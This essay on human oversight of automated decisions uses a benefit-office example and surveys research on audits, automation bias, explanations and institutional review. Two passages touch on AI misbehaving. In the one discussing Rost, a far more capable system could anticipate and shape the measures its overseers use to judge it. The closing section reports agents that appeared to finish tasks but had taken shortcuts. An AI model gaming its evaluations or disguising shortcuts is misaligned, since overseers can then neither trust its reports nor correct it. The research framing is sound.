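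In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner described nearly the opposite problem, in which someone is officially responsible for a result but has no real influence over it and serves as a rubber stamp. Susienka quotes a Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung that calls such overseers "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The Uber test driver, who faced prosecution while the company did not, is an obvious candidate, though she had more control than a clerk who is forbidden to override anything.

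Wagner's own proposals suggest a reply. His conditions for meaningful human involvement, such as enough time and the authority to change the decision, overlap with those the EDPS cites. An employer can meet these conditions, so overseers need not be powerless. The problem is still a strong objection to blaming people who are powerless, and if an employer doesn't meet the conditions, the sensible response is to hold the employer liable instead of the overseer.

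Brennan-Marquez, with Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, asked in *Strange Loops* (2019) what happens when human involvement is only apparent. A refusal letter may carry an official's name although she never opened the file. Conversely, a company may advertise an automated service that relies on hidden workers. Both practices mislead the people who deal with the system and make it harder for citizens to decide how much automation to allow. A claimant who believes that an official has already considered his case may see no point in asking for human review.

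A false signature doesn't rule out a genuine one, and an office could end this deception by stating in each letter whether anybody had looked beyond the score. Telling a claimant that nobody had read his file wouldn't give him a human decision, but he would at least know to ask for someone to read it.

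## Whether a supervisor must resemble what it supervises

Besides answering for her own decisions, the caseworker may want to supervise the model. According to the linking premise, she can't do this fully unless she and the model are alike with respect to F. The example of the shopkeeper and her calculator shows that this is not always true. But a calculator is an easy case, since anyone can redo a sum. People also supervise animals, experts and organisations whose workings they could never reproduce.

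### Dogs, doctors and companies

When a police dog sits down beside a suitcase to signal cocaine, its handler can't smell what it smelled, and no amount of training would enable her to. She and her employer supervise the dog mainly by testing it. A trainer hides samples in some boxes, leaves others empty, and counts how often the dog is right. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a good record in such tests can be reason enough to trust a dog's alert, as long as the defendant has a chance to challenge it.

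These checks can go wrong. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 teams of handlers and dogs search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives, and told the handlers that in some rooms a piece of paper marked the scent. The handlers reported alerts in most of the searches. Their expectations had influenced either the dogs or how they read the dogs, so a fair test needs a handler who doesn't know where the samples are.

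A handler and her dog do both get tired, bored and frightened, which helps her notice when the dog isn't working properly. But it doesn't help her assess whether a suitcase contains cocaine. A defender of the linking premise can accept this, because the premise is about following and the handler is only checking.

A patient has much more in common with his oncologist than a caseworker has with a model. With ten years of training, he could perhaps follow her reasons for recommending chemotherapy. Without that training, he can still ask how her other patients have fared, get a second opinion, or refuse. Their common humanity matters mostly because it allows another doctor to follow her reasons on his behalf. A caseworker could similarly rely on an engineer to follow the reasons for a model's output, if any engineer can follow them.

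Companies are harder to reconcile with the premise. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right. It needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He thinks companies and nation states qualify because social scientists can't explain their behaviour well without treating them as agents. He also suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence.

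A group can also decide on grounds that none of its members accepts, as List and Philip Pettit have shown. Suppose a claimant must meet three conditions to receive a benefit, and a tribunal of three judges votes on each condition separately. Each judge thinks the claimant fails a different condition. The claimant therefore passes all three by two votes to one, and the tribunal grants the benefit, although every judge would have refused it. An appeal court can still follow the tribunal's reasoning and find a legal error in it, even though none of the judges believes that reasoning.

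A defender could point out that the appeal court is also a group agent and that people staff both institutions. The same is true of a regulator and a company. But a regulator can assess a company's grounds because the law requires companies to keep accounts, inspectors can demand documents and interview staff, and all of this information is in a language inspectors understand. If a company based its decisions on a network that nobody could interpret, it would still be a group agent with human staff, but inspectors would no longer have the information they need to assess its grounds.

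List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have made them moral agents, or if someone has agreed to take over liability, or both. The first option would require a kind of resemblance, since a moral agent must be able to reason about what it ought to do. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that this option is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. That seems right for the benefit office, which can test its model and accept liability for it without first making it a moral agent.

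### What judges and citizens share

The best defence of the linking premise comes from political theory. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent enough citizen could follow it because judge and citizen "share a cognitive architecture". If a superintelligent system governed using mental operations that people cannot perform, even the most diligent citizen could not follow its reasoning.

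Rost separates *opacity*, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from *incomprehensibility*, where they couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access to it. He uses "opacity" more narrowly than most writers do. Only incomprehensibility would be a difference in kind between the system and its human supervisors. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is opaque because its developer claims trade-secret protection, but people could understand its calculations if they had access to them.

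Rost also explains why checking might fail. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Legislators can judge a central bank this way, because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor with the help of their own economists, and appoint someone else. If the bank is secretive, they can still question and replace the governor. But a system far more capable than its overseers could anticipate the measures they use to judge it, and shape the results. Rost argues that transparency, answerability and sanctions would then fail together, because all three depend on overseers who can evaluate the system independently.

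This would extend the linking premise from following to checking and institutional supervision. However, "cognitive comparability" covers both a similar architecture and a similar level of ability, and either can occur without the other. The caseworker shares no architecture with a simple weighted sum, yet she can follow it with a pocket calculator. Most of us have the same architecture as the mathematicians who proved Fermat's last theorem but will never follow the proof. The caseworker needs to be able to understand the grounds for a decision, which is different from having a mind like the decision-maker's, although such a mind is often a good sign that she can.

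Rost's definition of a "radical" gap in ability is also a problem. He calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the usual safeguards working, so it follows almost by definition that the safeguards fail when the gap is radical. He answers a related charge, that a test built from democratic theory is bound to reject a superhuman ruler, by pointing out that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't establish whether any real system has reached the point where oversight breaks down. He presents his case as prospective, and accepts that his verdict on such a system's legitimacy would change if better tools could make its reasoning accessible.

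The premise could be weakened to fit these examples by saying that a supervisor can assess only grounds she can understand. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it no longer mentions resemblance. A critic of oversight would have to show separately that she cannot understand the model's grounds, which is the argument about opacity again.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Some philosophers think we can be justified in trusting a process even if we cannot understand how it works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask how scientists can justifiably believe the results of a computer simulation when nobody could inspect all its steps. They compare this to mathematics, where nobody can examine every whole number, yet mathematicians prove things about all of them by methods such as induction. If scientists had to check every step of a computation before believing the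 result, they would have to give up most of computational science.

Durán and Formanek propose *computational reliabilism*, based on the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. The evidence of reliability can come from outside the process. They name four sources, which in the benefit office might look like this:

- *Verification and validation.* Engineers confirm that the program calculates what its designers intended, and compare its results with claims that officials have decided independently.
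- *Robustness analysis.* They vary the assumptions behind the model and see whether its results hold up.
- *A history of successes and failures.* They find out how well similar models have worked elsewhere.
- *Expert knowledge.* Doctors and benefit lawyers examine whether the model uses sensible information and gives plausible results.

Julian Newman disputed the need for such a theory. He argued that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and that programs with a clear modular structure aren't opaque. Durán and Formanek answered that good engineering also hides details, because it lets programmers use a component without knowing what happens inside it. Newman's remedy would also be hard to apply to a deep network, since training sets the weights and no programmer divides them into modules with separate jobs.

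All four sources require some way of telling whether a process's results are true, but none requires the person who trusts the process to resemble it. Engineers can measure the strain on a bridge and compare it with a simulation, but the benefit office can only compare the model's results with people's judgements.

### An audit of 300 decisions

Suppose the office picks 300 of the model's decisions at random and gives the files to an experienced official, without the scores. She decides each claim afresh, and her decisions all match the model's. If the model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. So the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. (The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the sample size.) At half an hour a file, the audit takes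 150 hours, a tenth of the time needed to consider all 3,000 of a month's claims properly.

This is useful to know, and the official can find it out without understanding the model. But an error rate of 1% would still mean 30 wrong decisions a month, and these may not be spread evenly across claimants. Suppose one claim in 200 involves a rehabilitation workshop, and the model gets all of these wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is then 0.5%. A sample of 300 would contain 1.5 workshop claims on average, but there is a 0.995^300, or about 22%, chance that it would contain none, in which case the audit would find no errors.

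The office could audit workshop claims separately. About 15 arrive each month, so collecting 300 would take 20 months. Someone would also have to realise beforehand that workshops matter, and the next unusual claimant might be the man whose old employer pays him out of kindness. Every claimant belongs to many groups with different error rates, and statistics alone can't determine which group is the right one for judging his case. The quick test for a matrix product avoids this problem because it checks the product itself.

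An audit also depends on agreement about what counts as an error. An official who applied the eight-hour rule strictly would see nothing wrong with refusing the workshop claimant. A colleague who considered the rule's purpose might count 12 of the same 300 decisions, or 4%, as errors. Even if they agreed on the standard, an official who misjudged 2% of files would report about six errors in a sample where the model had made none.

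The auditor therefore does need to share an understanding of the benefit's purpose with the legislators who created the benefit and the people who rely on it, rather than with the model. Perhaps only a being with judgement can understand that purpose, as a defender of the linking premise might argue, but this would be a requirement on the supervisor alone. The premise requires her to resemble the model, and the audit works equally well whether or not the model has judgement.

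### Fences and experience

Bounding can require even less understanding. A farmer who fences in a dog needs to know how high it can jump but doesn't need to know what it wants on the other side. The office can leave all refusals to people without knowing why the model proposes them. More selective limits require more knowledge, since nobody will think to send rehabilitation files to a caseworker unless they suspect the model handles them badly.

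*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people can responsibly use systems they don't fully understand if they have good judgement, good character and some knowledge of what the system does. Its examples are mostly military. It compares a skilled operator to an animal handler who has learned to notice small signs of what the animal is about to do. The operator similarly learns what a system can do and when it is close to its limits.

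They also treat judgement as a finite resource that runs low when someone is tired or overloaded. By default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should consider it if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for later decisions, and neither a more predictable system nor a colleague can take over some of the work. She might then let it shoot down incoming missiles but not select any other targets. If she has no idea what mistakes it might make or how serious they could be, she can't set sensible limits and shouldn't use it.

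Wood and Rebera almost reverse the linking premise. They think people make good overseers *because* people differ from machines. In their view, people respond to features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules, and can apply the same sensitivity to the system itself. Wood and Rebera argue that if anyone could codify these abilities, engineers would probably have built them into machines already. But a model can learn an ability that nobody has codified.

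The comparison with animals also gives some support to the view that resemblance matters. A handler can read her dog partly because it shows tiredness and fear in ways she recognises. The benefit model gives no such signs, and a score of 0.31 would look the same whether the file was ordinary or unlike anything in its training data. A dog also changes little from month to month, whereas developers may retrain a model within weeks, as Wood and Rebera themselves point out. Resemblance may therefore make it easier to develop a feel for something. Where it is missing, an office should test whether its staff's feel for the model predicts the model's mistakes.

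### From the overseer to the institution

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to rely so heavily on individual overseers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them, a claim that depends on experiments with overseers. The second is that, as a result, the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies adopt algorithms they shouldn't use at all.

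The policies also shift blame. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they chose to put the software into use.

Courts can contradict themselves here too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let them determine a sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that there is no point in using a score that can't change any decision.

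He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. He rules out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If it requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, using the algorithm only where research shows that it improves their decisions. An agency that wants human overseers must also show by experiment that they can do the job, ideally testing laypeople first and then practitioners.

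In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can reject it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

A city council needn't resemble a facial recognition network to do this, and following the network's calculations often wouldn't help. A councillor who understood every weight would still have to decide whether the police should be scanning people's faces. Green adds that even overseers who corrected every mistake would not make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable.

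His scheme has weaknesses too. A council can approve a bad system, and it relies on other people's tests. He also assumes that algorithms follow predetermined rules and so are unsuited to decisions that require discretion, which is truer of hand-written systems than of learned ones. Still, his default would let the benefit office divide tasks sensibly. It could automate the check against the income ceiling and leave people to decide what counts as work, until there was good evidence that a model helped them.

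*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers used to make of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that algorithms are consistent but rigid and people are flexible but inconsistent, and expect the combination to be flexible and consistent, but it can just as easily be slow, rigid and biased.

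One of their examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel indicated only whether the controls had signalled a valve to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. More alert operators might have worked this out, but a better panel would have shown it directly.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to settle what a person in an automated system is there to do, since correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity and slowing a process down are different jobs. They want lawmakers then to regulate the whole system, including its design and the organisation around it, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They take no position on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision. Premises (1) and (2) of the five-step argument are in effect a very short MABA-MABA list.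 Even if both are true, we can't infer from them how well a caseworker and a model will do together.

Overseers also have different roles. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein complains that most research treats human oversight as one generic thing. He distinguishes laws that require a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". A caseworker who signs refusals fits the first description, and a technician who monitors the model and can suspend it fits the second. The third suggests that oversight can be another kind of labour an organisation obtains to make its product. Goldenfein argues that organisations use these arrangements to balance legal compliance, efficiency and liability. The linking premise mostly concerns the final decision-maker, because a technician may do her job well without assessing the grounds of a particular refusal.

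### Humans against machines

In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) examined three EU policy documents on AI and concluded that they reproduced a harmful dichotomy between humans and machines while ignoring earlier research on the limits of human control. In her view, the emphasis on oversight reflects a broader fear of losing control. She warned that once lawmakers turn human control into legal rights and duties, it becomes harder to ask whether that control works.

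The benefit office shows why the dichotomy can mislead. Officials made the past decisions that the model learned from, a manager set the threshold, and a clerk entered workshop hours as work. So when the caseworker corrects the score, she is largely correcting her colleagues. But this doesn't refute premises (1) and (2), since people and computers could differ in kind even if the difference were a poor basis for policy. Koulu also sees a connection between human agency and the legitimacy of legal decisions, and wants scholars to examine it.

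*Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) makes a more radical criticism of Article 14 of the AI Act, calling human oversight "an institutionalized fiction". It argues that AI systems work with "operational images", strings of values that only other machines can read, and that whatever appears on the overseer's screen is a substitute made for human eyes. It concludes that oversight in the technical sense is impossible.

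A supervisor doesn't have to resemble what it supervises. Nobody can see radio waves, yet an engineer can tell from a meter whether a transmitter is too powerful. The meter substitutes for seeing the waves, and it works as long as its reading depends on their strength. The indicator light at Three Mile Island misled operators because it depended on the signal telling a valve to close, not on whether the valve had closed. Santuber and colleagues themselves mention promising findings in which people caught automated systems' mistakes.

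They propose treating oversight as a way for people to contest a system together, an idea they explore through an art installation. This is more useful than their argument about images. The claimant knows what he was doing in the workshop, while the model has no record of it and the caseworker may never ask. He can point out the mistake without resembling or understanding the model, as long as the refusal letter mentions the ten hours and somebody has to consider his reply.

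### Is anyone ever fully supervised?

The head of the benefit unit has the same kind of mind as her caseworkers, speaks their language and may once have done their job. She still can't assess the grounds of most of their decisions, because the unit handles 3,000 claims a month and she can read the notes on only a few. By the standard of premise (3), hardly anyone has ever fully supervised a subordinate. She relies on sampling files, keeping the difficult decisions for herself and watching how many refusals a tribunal overturns. She could also use these methods of checking and bounding on a model.

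A defender of the linking premise can answer that resemblance is necessary for full supervision but not sufficient, and that the head of the unit could at least follow any one decision if she took the time. This answer has some merit. Crootof and colleagues note that society has developed ways to question decision-makers and find errors in their reasoning, however opaque human minds are. A tribunal can ask an official whether she would have refused a claimant who did the same work unpaid, and compare her answer with her other decisions. But engineers can also rerun a model on such a case. People have had centuries to develop methods for questioning each other and only a few decades to develop them for computers, so a gap between the two sets of methods does not prove that people and computers differ in kind.

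Resemblance probably matters most because it reduces how much supervision is needed. The head of the unit can leave most files alone because her staff know what a workshop is, broadly want what she wants, and will tell her when a claim looks odd. The benefit model does not alert anyone to odd claims. Engineers could make it pass on every claim that scores close to 0.50, but the workshop claim scored 0.31 and would not be among them, so the office has to look for such cases itself. A system that could read the workshop's letter might flag some of them, so this difference may not be permanent. While it lasts, the office has good reason to audit the model more heavily than it audits its staff.

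## Experiments with human overseers

Experiments can test whether caseworkers who review a model's decisions improve them. Most experiments measure only whether the final decisions were right, so they test checking more directly than following. They are still relevant to the five-step argument, because if people and computers differ in kind in a way that defeats oversight, overseers should keep failing even with enough time, training and information. They should also find a model harder to oversee than an equally accurate person.

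### Sixty corrections and ninety new mistakes

Suppose a model grants or refuses 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A caseworker reviews every decision. She corrects 60 of the errors, but she also overturns 10% of the 900 right decisions, which creates 90 new errors. Including the 40 errors she missed, 130 decisions are now wrong, and accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%.

The caseworker is reasonably good at spotting errors, since she was six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. She still adds more errors than she corrects because right decisions outnumber wrong ones nine to one. To break even, she could overturn at most 60 right decisions, or about 6.7% of them. A better model would make her task harder. If it made only 50 errors and she overturned right and wrong decisions at the same rates, she would correct 30 errors and add 95, and accuracy would fall from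 95% to 88.5%.

However, accuracy may not be the right measure. Suppose her 60 corrections all reversed wrongful refusals, her 90 mistakes were all wrongful grants, and the office considered a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful grant. She would then have prevented twice as much harm as she caused.

These figures don't show why she made mistakes. An official who never saw the model's decisions could produce the same figures if she was right about 60% of the claims that the model got wrong and 90% of the others. She would be less accurate than the model, but she couldn't have misunderstood its reasoning, because she never looked at it. So a fall in accuracy when an office adds an overseer is not in itself evidence of a difference in kind.

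### When people improve on a model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as the caseworker does.

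An office that already has a model needs to know what a caseworker adds to it. In experiments where the AI alone did better than people alone, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, but where people did better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows this pattern particularly clearly, because the researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the model's accuracy the same and changed only the task. The model was right 73% of the time in both of these tasks:

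| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves rather than the model. A difference in kind between people and computers can't explain why people improved on the model in one task and not the other, because that difference existed in both tasks. A defender of the five-step argument could reply that the participants simply recognised the birds and never followed the model's grounds. That is probably true, but it means that people can check a model well without following its grounds.

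Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in newer experiments with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

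Both analyses also set a demanding standard by comparing the combination with the human or the system, whichever did better alone. In a small experiment, that better result may be partly luck. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call doing better than both "synergy" and consider it the most demanding of three forms of effective oversight, alongside taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors. A caseworker who prevents a rare disaster may be worth employing even if she slightly lowers average accuracy.

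### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with calculation long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which both clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

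Meehl saw that a formula could miss something obvious. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. The rehabilitation workshop is like the broken leg, a rare fact that the model has no field for and that changes what the other facts mean. But people who are free to override a formula tend to find such exceptions too often. In the worked example, the caseworker overrode 150 decisions and was right about only 60.

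A formula can do better than the experts it imitates. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that reproduced how individual psychologists diagnosed patients from a personality test. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists, because a formula applies the same policy every time, without the day-to-day variation in a person's judgement. The benefit model also learned from officials' decisions, so it might be more reliable than any of them but still repeat the errors they all make.

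These findings seriously weaken the claim that human judgement makes predictions more accurate, but they don't show that judgement adds nothing. Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that even formulas with crude, equal weights often predicted better than experts. He thought that people were good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements. People also had to decide which outcomes were worth predicting. In each of these studies, the researchers could score predictions against a later event, such as a relapse, but no later event will show whether unpaid help in a workshop *ought* to count as work.

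### Five explanations for failure

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS cites: *causal power*, *epistemic access*, *self-control* and *fitting intentions*. An overseer has no causal power if her stop button doesn't work, and self-control includes her ability to stay attentive in a dull job.

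None of these conditions requires her to resemble the system, and Sterz and colleagues state that she doesn't need perfect knowledge of her situation. If oversight fails, we can therefore look for the condition that was missing before concluding that no human could have succeeded. Several explanations may be true at once, but they predict different results:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
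|---|---|
| Automation bias | People who have the system miss errors that people without it catch |
| Time pressure | Overseers catch more errors when they have longer |
| Weak incentives | Overseers catch more errors when they gain from being right or must justify themselves |
| Missing information | Overseers correct a system well when they know relevant facts that it doesn't |
| Unlike reasoning | Overseers do worse with a model than with an equally accurate person, even when all the other problems are solved |

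There is good evidence for automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that flagged most of the events that needed a response. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded only about 59% of the time, while those without it responded to about 97% of the same events, even though both groups had the gauges in front of them. Experts are susceptible too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

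The flight aid did nothing that the students couldn't have done or understood themselves, so a difference between its reasoning and theirs can't explain why they relied on it too much. Whatever did cause this could also lead people to rely too much on a deep network.

### Time, incentives and training

In experiments, changing an overseer's circumstances often improves her performance. Charvi Rastogi, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' results with the help of a model, and found that those who had more time for a case were less likely to accept the model's mistakes. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues followed up the flight experiment by telling some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. These students missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

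Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants relied on the AI too much when checking its answer took a lot of effort, but less when they could earn more by being right. This suggests that overreliance is more a sensible way to save effort than an inability to understand the machine.

Training has had more limited effects. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) let some trainees experience failures of a diagnostic aid before they used it. These trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but still not completely. An office could try something similar by occasionally putting a known error in a caseworker's files and telling her afterwards whether she caught it.

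Making people think before they see the answer can also help. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people wait for an AI's recommendation, ask for it, or decide for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than adding explanations did, but people least liked the designs that helped them most.

Overseers still made mistakes after each of these changes, so the results don't rule out some further obstacle. But if differences between human and machine reasoning explained most of the failures, a little more time or a small bonus should not have helped much.

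### What the overseer knows

Child-welfare staff who answered calls about possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores, which created an accidental experiment. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them which scores were wrong and overriding certain scores required a supervisor's approval.

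The staff could see information that hadn't gone into the score, including what the caller had alleged. The caseworker who rings the workshop can also get information that the score doesn't include. A person who has only the model's data must interpret it better than the model does to improve on the score, and research on statistical prediction suggests that she usually won't. So an office that wants useful overrides should give caseworkers a telephone and time to use it, as well as a good view of the score.

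### Why explanations often don't help

Explanations of a model's output have a disappointing record of improving oversight, although good ones might be essential if the main problem were that people and models reason differently. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor the model's stated confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on a case's features, on similar examples, and on both. It found no evidence that any of them led people to rely on advice more appropriately than they did without an explanation. Practice doesn't always help either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after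 an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

The newer evidence is more encouraging. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. But this finding comes from an exploratory comparison between different experiments, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gain. The paper also compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that explanations helped anyone catch the AI's mistakes.

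An explanation probably helps only when it makes a mistake easier to check. If the caseworker learns that ten hours of work lowered the score by 0.90, she has a good reason to ask what the work was. If she learns only that "employment history" mattered, she may feel better informed and still have nothing to investigate. In the maze studies, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. (Progress in interpreting networks may eventually produce better explanations, but someone would still have to test them on overseers.)

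These results don't show whether overseers failed to understand the model or understood it but failed to use that understanding. A defender of the argument could say that the explanations didn't accurately describe how the model reached its decisions. To test that, researchers would need to give overseers an explanation known to be accurate, perhaps of a simple weighted sum, and see whether they did any better. If overseers still accepted the model's mistakes, inaccurate explanations couldn't be the reason.

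### Overseers with aims of their own

Overseers can also leave a mistake alone because they don't want to correct it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend money to. Some decided alone, some received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

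Participants followed the two models equally often. When they decided alone, they tended to favour women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the work for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

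The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the participants failed to understand the generic model. The researchers had told them that the model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. But participants earned more if the person they chose performed well. The generic model predicted performance better in the researchers' tests, so someone who cared mostly about the money had a reason to follow it.

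Most participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. In interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition, fitting intentions, covers this failure better than any theory about how computers reason.

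### Oversight in a job centre

Participants in laboratory experiments have no manager discouraging them from overriding the computer. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their workplaces. Her study of the Polish system for sorting jobseekers used several methods and identified four kinds of influence on how staff supervised it: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself.

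The Polish system is a good test because its calculations were simple. As GISWatch describes it, staff interviewed a jobseeker with the help of a computer, the system gave each piece of data between 0 and 8 points, and the result determined the person's profile and what help they could apply for. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, staff changed the profile in fewer than 1% of cases. Most profiles may have been right, so the low override rate doesn't prove that oversight was bad. But if staff did miss mistakes, it wasn't because the calculations were too complex for a human to follow.

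Sztandar-Sztanderska's study can show which circumstances shape oversight, but not how much better staff would have done if one of those circumstances had changed. To measure that, an employment service would have to vary the circumstances deliberately, for instance by halving the workload in some offices and not in others. Green proposes that agencies test their overseers before relying on them, and such tests would produce this kind of evidence.

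### People overseeing software agents

Agents that write software are harder to oversee, because an overseer may have to assess hundreds of steps rather than a single score. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used such agents at work, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed what it produced. Because the agents' code was hard to review, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

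In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They tested the code and looked at its results, but when they missed a defect, none of their checks could have revealed it. They were about equally confident in every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Better tools may increase confidence without increasing accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who used a new display of the steps taken by a computer-operating agent felt surer of their decisions but were not meaningfully more accurate.

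*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice. The worked example adds another reason, which is that an overseer has less to gain and more to lose when most of the decisions she reviews are right.

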